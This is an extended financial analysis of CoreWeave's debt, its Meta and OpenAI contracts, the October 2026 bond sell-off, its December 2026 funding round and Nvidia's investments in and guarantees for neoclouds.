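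Customer prepayments are becoming more important. At the end of March, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue, which is money that customers have paid or owe for computing they haven't received. That was twice what it owed on its ordinary unsecured notes. According to Global Data Center Hub, customers advanced $2.1 billion in the third quarter, which was more than CoreWeave's operating cash flow but much less than the $7.5 billion by which its spending exceeded its cash income.

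On 10 November 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026). That is about a quarter of CoreWeave's planned capital expenditure for 2026. Intrator also told analysts that customers and hardware partners would provide most of the capital the company needs in 2027.

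CoreWeave didn't say how much of the $9 billion would come from Meta. If Meta paid the usual 15% to 25% in advance on the September 2025 order, CoreWeave would have received $2.1 billion to $3.6 billion, but a customer as large as Meta may have negotiated different terms.

Prepayment can benefit both sides when the customer can borrow at a lower rate than the supplier. Suppose Meta can borrow at 5% and CoreWeave at 8%. Repaying an $850 million loan over five years would cost Meta $196 million a year and CoreWeave $213 million. If Meta pays the $850 million upfront and CoreWeave cuts its yearly fees by $205 million, Meta gains $9 million a year and CoreWeave gains $8 million. But Meta risks losing the money if CoreWeave fails before delivering the computing.

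24/7 Wall St. notes that prepayments don't show up as debt. But CoreWeave still has to provide the computing or, in many cases, return the money, and it can't collect those fees again once the machines are running. In the OpenAI loan, the forecast of contract income leaves out what the customer has already paid, so a large prepayment reduces the income available to support further borrowing.

### Who loses if the chips are worth little in 2031

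CoreWeave's shareholders would bear most of the loss. Meta doesn't own the chips and can return them when its order ends on 14 December 2031. The lenders should have recovered nearly all their money from Meta's fees by then. The loan runs until 31 March 2032, but the subsidiary repays it monthly. The fixed rate in the loan agreement is based on an average life of 3.14 years.

In the example above, the fees alone repay the whole loan. If the chips had no resale value, CoreWeave would lose a profit it hoped to make on this contract, but it could still repay the loan.

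The August 2026 loan is riskier in this respect. Its customer contracts are shorter than its term of about five years, according to *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), by CoreWeave's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. CoreWeave has to renew them or find new customers. If a contract behind an $850 million loan at 8% ended after three years, CoreWeave would still owe about $380 million. If old chips were hard to rent out by then, CoreWeave would have to make up the difference, or the lenders would lose money.

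CoreWeave also has to keep paying rent on its buildings. Its data centre and office leases had an average of 11 years left in March 2026, so many will outlast current customers' contracts. It can put new chips in the buildings, but would have to pay for those too.

How long GPUs keep their value is disputed. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave recorded $1.1 billion of depreciation, the share of its equipment's cost that it counts as an expense each period, on an average of about $28 billion of equipment and software in use. That rate implies a lifespan of a little over six years. Had CoreWeave spread the cost over four years, the expense would have been about $600 million higher that quarter, and the net loss about $1.3 billion instead of $740 million.

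The case for a shorter life is that Nvidia releases better chips about once a year. An old chip may still work well, but a new one could do several times as much with the same electricity. This is a serious problem for a company that is short of power. At some point CoreWeave would earn more by replacing working chips with new ones.

Rents for Ampere chips, which first went on sale in 2020, were still rising sharply in 2026, as were rents for Hopper chips. This evidence comes mainly from CoreWeave and Nvidia, which aren't neutral, but it makes a useful life of only three or four years look too pessimistic for those generations.

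The rents are weaker evidence about the chips in Meta's order, because the shortage that supports them could end before December 2031. AI companies have also bought far more GPUs since 2025 than they did in 2020, so many more old chips will be up for rent at about the same time. Most of Meta's machines will probably be around five years old in December 2031. If CoreWeave writes them off over six years, a sixth of their cost, or about $1.4 billion for the whole order, will still be on its books.

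## Did the deal make CoreWeave a safer business?

Meta's order made CoreWeave less dependent on any one customer and gave it a contract it can borrow against at a fairly low interest rate. But CoreWeave has borrowed heavily to fulfil all its contracts at once. A year after the order, investors were pricing its unsecured bonds as if default was a real possibility.

### The case in September 2025

Microsoft provided 71% of CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter of 2025, up from 62% in 2024 and 35% in 2023. Microsoft builds its own data centres and rents from other neoclouds, so it could have let its CoreWeave contracts lapse.

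In the last week of September, CoreWeave announced two orders that could reduce Microsoft's share of its business as it delivered on them. OpenAI's order, worth up to $6.5 billion, followed orders of up to $11.9 billion in March and up to $4 billion in May, bringing its total to as much as $22.4 billion. Meta's order, worth up to $14.2 billion, came five days after OpenAI's September order.

CoreWeave's future revenue already depended much less on Microsoft than its current revenue did. OpenAI's first two orders came to about half of CoreWeave's $30 billion backlog in June 2025. On the November 2025 results call, Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said the largest customer's share of the backlog had fallen from about 85% at the start of the year to 50% in the summer and 35% in September. By the summer, the largest customer was probably OpenAI.

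For the years after 2025, Meta's order mainly reduced CoreWeave's dependence on OpenAI. This may have helped CoreWeave more than reducing its dependence on Microsoft would have, because OpenAI was losing money and needed investors to keep funding it, while Meta could pay from its profits.

### The largest customer's share of revenue

The share of revenue from CoreWeave's largest customer has since fallen by more than half. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) puts it at 30% for the quarter ending in September 2026. The equivalent figure for Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud provider, was 33%.

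The largest customer's share of revenue fell because other customers grew, and that customer probably didn't cut its spending. In the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft accounted for 71% of CoreWeave's revenue of about $1.2 billion, or about $860 million. In the third quarter of 2026, the largest customer's 30% share was about $1.1 billion. Revenue from all the other customers rose from about $350 million to $2.6 billion between those quarters.

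CoreWeave's filing identifies its big customers by letter instead of name, and at least three companies could be the largest. Microsoft could be if its spending has grown even modestly since 2025. OpenAI could be too, since its $22.4 billion, spread over five years, comes to about $1.1 billion a quarter. Meta's September 2025 order would bring in only about $700 million a quarter when fully running, but Meta has other orders.

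The largest customer's share is 30%, so two others could be almost as big. Most of CoreWeave's large customers are also AI developers, including Anthropic, a customer since April 2026. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta could all want less computing at the same time. Jane Street, a trading firm, is the main exception among the known customers, but the $6 billion agreement it signed in April 2026 is less than 5% of the current backlog.

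### Meta's share of the backlog

CoreWeave's backlog rose from $104 billion in June 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*) to $132.5 billion in September. The company also delivered $3.7 billion of computing in those three months, so it must have added roughly $32 billion of new business.

Meta's two known orders total about $35 billion, or 27% of the $132.5 billion. The table shows the same calculation for OpenAI, assuming it has ordered nothing more since September 2025.

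| | Share of backlog, September 2025 | Share of backlog, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ($22.4 billion at both dates) | 40% | 17% |
| Meta ($14.2 billion, then $35.2 billion) | 26% | 27% |

On these figures, Meta's share has hardly changed, because its orders grew about as fast as the backlog. Everyone else's share rose from about a third to more than half. Meta may now be the largest customer in the backlog, although CoreWeave may have signed a larger contract with someone else.

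These shares are rough estimates because the backlog counts only revenue CoreWeave still expects, while order values include fees it has already earned. If CoreWeave had earned $2 billion from Meta's orders by September 2026, Meta's share would be 25%. CoreWeave may also count less than the maximum for an order worth "up to" a given sum. The 40% estimate for OpenAI in September 2025 was clearly too high, since Intrator said no customer had more than about 35%.

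Any Meta orders missing from the total would raise Meta's share. Bloomberg reported a separate Meta agreement worth more than $5 billion in early 2026, which would bring the share to about 30%. Some of the $32 billion added over the summer could also be Meta's. A reasonable estimate is 25% to 30%, but the true share could be higher.

### The October 2026 sell-off

Investors had been getting more nervous about CoreWeave's debt for months before October 2026. At the end of June, a five-year credit default swap, which pays out if CoreWeave defaults, cost about 5.5% of the insured amount per year. By 12 October it cost 8.8%, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026).

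CoreWeave meanwhile kept raising its spending. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, warned in November 2025 that capital expenditure in 2026 would be well over double that of 2025, as Gerut reported. In August 2026 the company raised its spending forecast by another $4 billion. In September it planned to raise $3 billion in convertible debt and up to $2.92 billion by selling shares (Sunil, 2026, *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave plans $3 billion debt offering amid AI infrastructure boom*). The Federal Reserve raised interest rates that month for the first time since 2023.

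CoreWeave's bonds fell on Tuesday 13 October and again on Wednesday, when its shares lost 15.5% in their worst day since February. On Thursday morning the shares fell another 6% before the market opened, and the yield on one bond passed 16%. By Friday the shares had lost more than 25% in five trading days. They lost more than 40% over all of October, according to the Austrian report *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (trend, 2026).

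*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that the trigger for Wednesday's selling was hard to identify. One possible trigger is the higher-than-expected inflation figure published early that day, which briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.3%. When safe bonds pay more, investors demand more from risky ones too. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CoreWeave's bonds had started falling a day earlier, and its shares closed near their low for the week so far even though long-term government yields had come back down by the evening.

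Investors were also losing confidence in AI companies generally. An index of chip makers' shares fell for the sixth day in a row on Wednesday, and several companies, including the Australian data centre operator Firmus, had delayed their stock market listings.

The worry specific to CoreWeave was that it had borrowed too much too quickly. Craig Manchuck, a bond manager at Osterweis, told MarketWatch that investors feared the company would run out of ways to raise more. David Royal of the financial firm Thrivent said companies that borrow for short periods can't afford to replace that debt at 15% interest.

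The doubts were about whether CoreWeave could keep financing its side of the contracts. None of these reported causes involves a customer cancelling an order or failing to pay. Intrator told staff in a memo that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company and act irrationally. CoreWeave said in a statement that its backlog "more than supports" its debt obligations.

### Which bonds yielded 16%

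Reports of the sell-off give different figures partly because they cover different bonds. The 16% yield was on a bond due in October 2031, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). CoreWeave issued that bond in April 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), a Reuters story. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) covers bonds issued in June at an initial yield of 9.675%. The chart in Phillips and Peck's article shows a bond due in July 2032, which may or may not be the June issue.

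| Bond | Yield in mid-October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Issued in April 2026, due October 2031 | above 15% on 14 October, briefly above 16% the next day | MarketWatch, BNN Bloomberg |
| Issued in June 2026 | about 15% | EconoTimes |
| Due July 2032 | above 15% on 14 October | Phillips and Peck |

The April bond issue was for $2.75 billion and pays 9.75% a year. On 14 October it traded at 81 cents on the dollar. At a 16% yield, the price would be about 79 cents, so the "15%" and "16%" headlines differ by only about two cents in price.

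CoreWeave pays $268 million a year in interest on these bonds. Replacing them with new ones at 16% would raise that to $440 million.

S&P rates these unsecured bonds B, but Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, told MarketWatch that they were trading more like bonds rated CCC, a considerably riskier category. The average US junk bond yielded about 8.1% at the time, roughly half the yield on CoreWeave's bonds.

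By 15 October, insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 10% a year. The Reuters story says this implies a chance of nearly 63% that the company defaults within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. A common approximation is:

chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−5s ÷ (1 − R))

Here s is the yearly cost of insurance, and R is the share of their money that lenders would recover after a default. With s at 10%, the formula gives a 63% chance of default if lenders recover half. S&P expects holders of CoreWeave's unsecured notes to recover only 10% to 30%, which lowers the implied chance to between 43% and 51%. The chance falls because the insurer loses more on each default, so the same price covers fewer defaults.

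Even that default probability is probably too high as a forecast, because sellers of default insurance charge extra for taking on risk. It also applies to the parent company's debt, and a default there wouldn't automatically stop Meta from paying the subsidiary that runs its machines.

### The third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave's results, published on 10 November, were better than investors had feared. Revenue was $3.66 billion, while analysts had expected $3.55 billion. The company raised its 2026 revenue forecast from $12.4–13.2 billion to $13–13.3 billion. The shares rose more than 7% in late trading, according to trend.

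The table compares the quarter with the one before.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Net interest expense | $640 million | $846 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 25% | 23% |
| Net loss | $626 million | $709 million |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | $35.6 billion | about $47 billion |
| Backlog | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

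Without the interest on its debt, CoreWeave would have made about $140 million before tax. So its revenue covers the cost of running and replacing its machines, if they last about six years, as CoreWeave assumes, but not yet the interest.

The interest bill will probably keep rising. CoreWeave added more than $11 billion of debt during the quarter, so it paid interest on much of that for only part of the three months. At the same average rate, $47 billion of debt would cost about $960 million a quarter. The $37 billion to $39 billion of capital expenditure planned for 2026 will probably increase the bill further.

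### New money in December

On 7 December 2026, CoreWeave announced more than $9.5 billion of new funding from four sources, according to *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Source | Amount | What CoreWeave gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| Loan secured on a Meta contract | up to about $4.35 billion | interest at SOFR plus 3 percentage points |
| Jane Street | $3 billion | new shares, and warrants to buy more |
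| An unnamed new customer | more than $1.5 billion | computing, later |
| Share sales on the open market | about $650 million | new shares |

The loan is the best evidence that Meta's business has made CoreWeave safer. A month earlier, the company had ruled out new unsecured debt because it was too expensive. But lenders would still lend against Meta's promise to pay, and Fitch expected to rate the loan A-minus. Even if SOFR were 5%, the loan's interest rate would be 8%, half the yield that the October 2031 bonds had reached.

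Lenders did charge more than before. The margin on the March loan, which is also secured on Meta's contracts, was 2.25 points. The extra 0.75 points would cost CoreWeave about $33 million a year on the full amount. The lenders also reportedly paid $98.75 for every $100 they will get back. The higher price may partly reflect Meta's own finances, which weakened over those nine months. CoreWeave was still finalising the loan when it made the announcement.

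The terms of Jane Street's investment were less favourable to CoreWeave than they looked. Jane Street paid $60 for each share, 25% above the market price of $47.94, but each share came with a warrant, a right to buy another share from CoreWeave at a fixed price of $95 until December 2031. Cape Fear Advisors values each warrant at about $18 to $32, depending on how much the share price is likely to swing. That leaves $28 to $42 for the share itself, which is below the market price.

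Jane Street has ordered $6 billion of computing from CoreWeave and has put $4 billion into the company's shares in 2026, including $1 billion in April. It said it was confident CoreWeave could support its AI computing needs. A customer that depends on a supplier has a reason to keep it in business, so this investment is weaker evidence of the shares' value than the same purchase by an ordinary fund would be.

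CoreWeave said the $9.5 billion would cover the parent company's funding needs for its existing backlog until the end of 2027, according to 金融界's *Jane Street再向CoreWeave(CRWV.US)注资30亿美元 助力明年底前订单交付* (2026). If so, the company has removed much of the immediate danger that worried bondholders in October. But the statement excludes its subsidiaries' borrowing needs and any new contracts. CoreWeave has been adding contracts quickly, and each one needs more machines.

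### What the optimists say

Optimists point first to CoreWeave's signed contracts, most of which are take-or-pay. This backlog of future revenue is 2.8 times the company's debt, but CoreWeave has to buy machines to earn it. If the other contracts are like Meta's, equipment, buildings and power supply will take about 60% of the revenue, or around $80 billion. CoreWeave has already bought some of this equipment, but it still owes most of the money it spent.

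They also argue that the customers are strong. Meta, which accounts for perhaps a quarter or more of the backlog, very likely can pay. But its ability to pay protects the lenders who financed the machines it uses much better than it protects bondholders of the parent company, CoreWeave, who are paid after those lenders.

The parent is also exposed to most of the company's debt. At the end of September, only about $5.3 billion, or 11% of the total, was non-recourse, meaning that the lenders generally can't pursue the parent if a subsidiary fails to pay.

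Margins have also improved. CoreWeave's adjusted operating margin reached double digits in the third quarter, a quarter ahead of plan, and Intrator called it "a breakout quarter", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule* (2026). This is a recovery from a weak start to the year. The same margin was 16% in the third quarter of 2025 and 21% a year before that, according to Parameter, a financial news site. The margin also excludes interest, and CoreWeave would have needed a margin of about 23% just to cover its interest in the latest quarter.

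The optimists' best argument may be that CoreWeave can rent out its older chips again. More than 130,000 of its GPUs come off contract in 2027 and about 170,000 more in 2028. CEO Michael Intrator says customers are already competing for them, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026). At $2.74 an hour each, the October index price for an H100, the 2027 group would bring in about $3.1 billion a year. CoreWeave will have paid off much of the debt on those chips by then, so more of the revenue would be profit.

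But "already spoken for" overstates what Intrator said. Customers competing for capacity haven't signed for it yet, and prices could fall before they do. Meta's order carries less of this risk because it runs until December 2031.

### What the sceptics say

Sceptics mainly complain that CoreWeave loses more as it grows because it funds growth with debt. One analyst quoted by Dina after the November results called it "a structurally challenged business". Defenders reply that CoreWeave starts paying interest before new machines bring in revenue, so interest should take up a smaller share of revenue as more of them start running. That share fell from 25% to 23% in the third quarter, but such a small change in one quarter is weak evidence for either side.

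Critics also say that CoreWeave always needs new money. If the third quarter's cash shortfall of $7.5 billion continued, the $9.5 billion raised in December would last less than four months. CoreWeave answers that loans secured on customers' contracts will pay for most of the equipment, so the parent company has to provide only the rest. This works as long as lenders keep accepting the contracts as collateral. CoreWeave could also slow its growth by signing fewer contracts, but it would still have to deliver what it has already sold.

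Sceptics also say that CoreWeave has too few buyers. The drop from 71% to 30%, which is partly due to the Meta order, weakens that criticism. But the big customers could still all cut back together when their contracts end. Several of them also build data centres, and Meta may start selling computing itself.

These criticisms are mostly about the whole company, and Meta's order is one of its safer parts. CoreWeave probably needs $8 billion to $9 billion of equipment to fill the order, which is less than a fifth of its debt, and the loan for the order is mostly non-recourse. Without the order, CoreWeave would have had less debt, but it would have relied more on OpenAI and had less to offer lenders when bond investors turned against it.

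### The share price since the deal

CoreWeave's shares closed at $136.85 on 30 September 2025, the day the company disclosed Meta's order. Their last price before the December 2026 offering was $47.94, 65% lower but still above the $40 IPO price. On 7 December the shares were down more than 10% before the market opened, but the loss narrowed to 2% after the funding announcement, according to 金融界.

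Over the same period, quarterly revenue rose 2.7 times and the backlog rose 2.4 times. The shares could still fall because shareholders get paid only after every lender, and the debt grew too. CoreWeave has also issued new shares, so each share is a claim on a smaller part of the business.

The fall is therefore poor evidence that Meta's order was a mistake, but it shows how much investors' expectations have dropped. Jane Street's warrants have an exercise price of $95, so they are worth exercising only if the shares roughly double by December 2031. Even that price is 31% below the close on the day of the Meta announcement.

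## Is Nvidia financing demand for its own chips?

Nvidia is to some extent financing demand for its own chips, but its money covers only a small part of what CoreWeave spends, and Meta pays for its order with money that doesn't come from Nvidia. The accusation that Nvidia funds its own sales fits CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI better, because Nvidia has invested in OpenAI too.

### The accusation

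In circular financing, a supplier funds its own customers, who then spend the money on its products. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in a cloud company, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $1 billion of sales, but in effect it has swapped chips for shares. If the cloud company finds enough paying customers, the shares may be worth the $1 billion. If it doesn't, the sales made demand look stronger than it was, and they will probably fall when the chip maker stops investing.

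Critics were already accusing Nvidia of financing demand for its own chips when CoreWeave disclosed Meta's order in September 2025. Two weeks earlier, CoreWeave had announced that Nvidia would buy any computing capacity it couldn't sell. Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called the purchase the latest of the circular deals that had raised AI companies' valuations and added to fears of a bubble.

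### Supplier, customer and shareholder

All of CoreWeave's GPUs come from Nvidia. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, this is because its customers' contracts specify Nvidia chips. CoreWeave doesn't publish what it pays for them, and some of the money passes through server makers such as Dell before it reaches Nvidia.

Nvidia is also a CoreWeave customer. It agreed to rent back its own chips in a $1.3 billion deal called Project Osprey, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on Nvidia's support for neoclouds. Parekh describes Nvidia as CoreWeave's second-largest customer around the time CoreWeave went public. The second-largest customer in 2024 provided about 15% of CoreWeave's revenue, or roughly $290 million.

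Project Osprey is the clearest example of circularity. Nvidia sold the chips and rented them back, so it could report the sale first and pay the rent over time. If it had kept the chips, it would have had no sale to report. Nvidia presumably needed the computing, so the demand was real, but it came from Nvidia itself.

At the end of March 2025, Nvidia owned 24.2 million CoreWeave shares, or 7.0% of the publicly traded Class A shares, according to Nvidia's *Schedule 13G* (2025). BNN Bloomberg (2026) put the stake at 6.3% just before the January purchase, when Nvidia was the third-largest shareholder. Nvidia then bought 22.9 million new shares at $87.20 each, raising its stake to 11.5%, according to its *Schedule 13G/A* (2026). Counting the Class B shares, which give CoreWeave's founders most of the votes, Nvidia owned about 9% of the company.

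Gerut gave a higher figure, close to 13%, in August 2026, perhaps because of a different share count or purchases on the open market. If Nvidia still holds the January shares, it has lost money on them. They were worth about $1.1 billion at $47.94, the price before CoreWeave's December offering.

| Date | Nvidia's role | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing | supplier of all CoreWeave's GPUs | not published |
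| By March 2025 | customer, renting back its own chips | $1.3 billion |
| 31 March 2025 | shareholder | 7.0% of Class A shares |
| 9 September 2025 | buyer of unsold capacity until April 2032 | $6.3 billion initially |
| January 2026 | buyer of new shares | $2.0 billion, raising its stake to 11.5% of Class A shares |

### The promise to buy unsold capacity

CoreWeave announced a $6.3 billion order from Nvidia on 15 September 2025 (Varghese, 2025). Until 13 April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity covered by the order that CoreWeave can't sell to its own customers. If the order covered 10,000 GPUs and CoreWeave rented out 9,000, Nvidia would pay for the other 1,000.

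The order, like Meta's promise to buy Nebius's unsold computing, costs the guarantor little when computing is scarce but a lot when there is a glut. In August 2026 Intrator told analysts that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", so Nvidia is probably paying little or nothing under the order.

Nvidia said in 2025 that the order guaranteed that computing would be in place when needed, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). It noted that large data centres take a long time to build. That is a sensible reason to get capacity built before customers have signed for it, but the order makes less sense as a way for Nvidia to secure computing for its own use, since none would be left for it when computing was scarce.

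The order can help CoreWeave even if Nvidia never pays. Sacra's company profile, *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*, calls Nvidia a "demand insurer" and argues that the guarantee makes CoreWeave's data centres easier to finance. Lenders worry less about idle machines if a very profitable company has promised to rent them.

The guarantee protects CoreWeave's lenders against weak demand much better than against CoreWeave's own failure, because CoreWeave still has to deliver the capacity and meet service requirements. Converge Digest reports that either company can terminate the agreement on 30 days' notice after a breach, or if the other enters insolvency proceedings that last more than 90 days.

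### Following a dollar from Meta

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. When fully running, the September 2025 order would cost it about $700 million a quarter, or about 1% of its $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Meta has also started borrowing more to pay for AI, so some of its money now comes from bond investors. But Nvidia isn't known to have invested in Meta or guaranteed its debts.

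The table shows roughly where each dollar goes if the order covers 1,500 racks at Bernstein's estimated cost, and if CoreWeave borrows the full $8.9 billion at 7% and repays it over five years.

| Who receives it | Cents from each dollar Meta pays |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, server makers and other suppliers of computing hardware | 36 |
| Builders and suppliers of power and cooling equipment | 26 |
| Lenders, as interest | 14 |
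| Electricity companies | 4 |
| Staff, repairs, other costs and CoreWeave's profit | 20 |

Bernstein's estimate is for an earlier rack. At the minimum price that IREN seems to be paying Dell for GB300s, the first line would be about 40 cents. Nvidia gets only part of that and has to pay its own suppliers from its share.

Nvidia's sale depends at first on borrowed money, because Nvidia gets paid long before Meta has paid most of its fees. But outside lenders advance the money for the machines, and they risk their own money because they trust Meta to pay.

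CoreWeave could have used some of Nvidia's $2 billion to pay for equipment costs that its lenders don't cover. The loan behind Meta's contracts finances up to 90% of equipment costs, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). CoreWeave has to find at least the other 10%, which would be about $510 million if the computing hardware for the September order cost $5.1 billion.

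A CoreWeave spokesperson told Reuters that the $2 billion would go to research, staff and other data centre expenses, not Nvidia hardware, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in CoreWeave to Speed AI Data-Center Expansion*. This is a weak defence, because if Nvidia's cash pays for salaries, CoreWeave can spend more of its own cash on chips. A better defence is that even if Nvidia had funded the whole $510 million, lenders would have funded nine times as much, and Meta's fees would ultimately pay for all of it.

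### When the customer depends on investors

OpenAI relies partly on investors to pay for its CoreWeave orders, and Nvidia is one of them, according to Parekh. Some of Nvidia's money can therefore go to OpenAI, then to CoreWeave as fees, and back to Nvidia as payment for chips. The same could happen with Anthropic, another CoreWeave customer in which Nvidia has invested.

Even in this circle, at most about 40 cents of each dollar that Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI pays to CoreWeave returns to Nvidia and the other hardware suppliers, if OpenAI's contracts have costs like Meta's. OpenAI also gets money from other investors and paying users, and nobody outside the company can tell which bills Nvidia's money paid.

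Nvidia's support for OpenAI's own data centres is more directly linked to chip sales. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a $105 billion guarantee for PORTS-Pike, an OpenAI campus under construction in Ohio. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing are under way. That makes Nvidia less likely to have to pay for a campus that OpenAI never builds. But Nvidia may still be financing demand for its own chips, since a customer may choose them partly to get the guarantee.

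Meta doesn't rely on Nvidia's investment to pay CoreWeave. If Nvidia stopped supporting AI companies, Meta would still owe the same fees and could still pay them, but OpenAI might have to find another investor.

### How large Nvidia's support is

Nvidia's $2 billion is about 5% of the $37 billion to $39 billion in capital expenditure that CoreWeave plans for 2026. The table also compares the capacity order with CoreWeave's finances. For 2025, it uses the capital expenditure forecast of $12 billion to $14 billion that Gerut reported that November.

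| Nvidia's support | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $2.0 billion of shares | CoreWeave's planned capital expenditure in 2026 | 5% |
| $2.0 billion of shares | new debt (net), shares and customer prepayments, January to September 2026 ($32.4 billion) | 6% |
| Capacity order, about $950 million a year if Nvidia had to pay it all | CoreWeave's revenue forecast for 2026 | 7% |
| Shares and capacity order together, $8.3 billion | capital expenditure forecasts for 2025 and 2026 | 16% to 17% |

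The last row counts a guarantee as if it were cash, which favors the critics' argument, but it leaves out Nvidia's earlier share purchases and the $1.3 billion rental deal.

These percentages may understate Nvidia's influence, because a small investment could lead to much larger chip sales. Lenders rarely cover the full cost of a project, and CoreWeave can't borrow the rest against the same contract. One of its recent loans covers only 70% of spending. On those terms, $2 billion from Nvidia would support $6.7 billion of spending. If lenders covered 90%, it would support $20 billion.

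This is a good argument, but Nvidia supplied only part of the money that fills this gap. In the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave raised about $21 billion outside the loans secured on particular contracts, mostly from notes and convertible notes. Nvidia provided about a tenth of that $21 billion. Without Nvidia, CoreWeave would have had to build less or pay more to raise money, but most of its purchases would probably have gone ahead.

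### What critics and Nvidia make of it

Cape Fear Advisors' *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (2026) is harsher, describing neoclouds as a place for Nvidia to put chips that "have to move". This would be a serious problem if Nvidia had trouble selling its chips, but in 2026 rents were rising even for old ones, and Nvidia could probably have sold CoreWeave's share to someone else.

Parekh suggests that Nvidia also wants more customers who will stay with it, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all buy its chips while developing their own. If so, Nvidia's support affects who buys the chips more than how many it sells, at least while chips are scarce. In a glut, the same support could hide a fall in demand.

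Nvidia has made such commitments to many companies besides CoreWeave. As of its July quarter, it had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support data centres, and more than $7 billion of direct investments in AI cloud companies. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives the total and compares Nvidia to a central bank. That total is about four times Nvidia's July-quarter data centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers, which were about $40 billion.

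Kress told analysts in August that "risk is limited". She argued that if a customer defaulted, Nvidia could move the chips to others, and that the commitments wouldn't all fall due at once. Nvidia can absorb some losses, since it made $64.9 billion of profit in its third quarter alone. But in a glut, many neoclouds would probably fail at the same time, when other customers for the chips would be hardest to find. Her argument also covers only Nvidia's potential losses and doesn't address the critics' main complaint, which is about what its sales figures mean.

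In November she said Nvidia was supporting neoclouds and AI developers because they were growing faster than their "balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". Nvidia would remain "disciplined and selective" in helping them, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026). This partly concedes the critics' point, because it means that some customers couldn't buy as many chips without Nvidia's help. She argues that these companies have real demand from their own customers and lack only the credit to meet it. That demand is easy to verify for the Meta order, since Meta has signed a contract for the computing.

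CoreWeave's shares rose 9% in late trading after those comments, and shares in Nebius and IREN rose slightly more. Investors may have been relieved that Nvidia would keep helping neoclouds. Nvidia had also just reported strong results, which lifted many other technology shares.

### Nvidia's part in CoreWeave's plans for 2027

In January 2026, Nvidia and CoreWeave also agreed to work together on more than 5 gigawatts of new data centres by 2030. They intend to use Nvidia's financial strength to get land, power and buildings sooner, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*, a notice from CoreWeave's lawyers. At Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, 5 gigawatts would cost about $175 billion, so Nvidia's $2 billion investment would cover about 1%. The published description gives no amount for any further help from Nvidia.

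Nvidia seems to have only a small direct part in CoreWeave's funding for 2027. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that CoreWeave wouldn't need another Nvidia guarantee, according to Parekh. CoreWeave plans to rely mainly on contract-backed loans, customer prepayments, supplier credit and its own cash flow. Nvidia wasn't a named source of the $9.5 billion in funding that CoreWeave announced in December. Jane Street paid $3 billion for 50 million CoreWeave shares, which is more shares than Nvidia's entire reported holding.

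Nvidia's existing $6.3 billion capacity order could still matter in 2027, when more than 130,000 of CoreWeave's GPUs come off contract. Those GPUs could earn roughly $3.1 billion a year, so the order would cover about two years of their revenue. If demand fell and the order applied to those GPUs, Nvidia would have to start paying for some of them.

Supplier credit is harder to assess. CoreWeave owed suppliers $6.9 billion at the end of September, up from $4.2 billion three months earlier, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The firm's analysis doesn't name the lenders, which may be server makers. If Nvidia is among the lenders, it is financing more of CoreWeave's purchases than its share purchases and the capacity order suggest.
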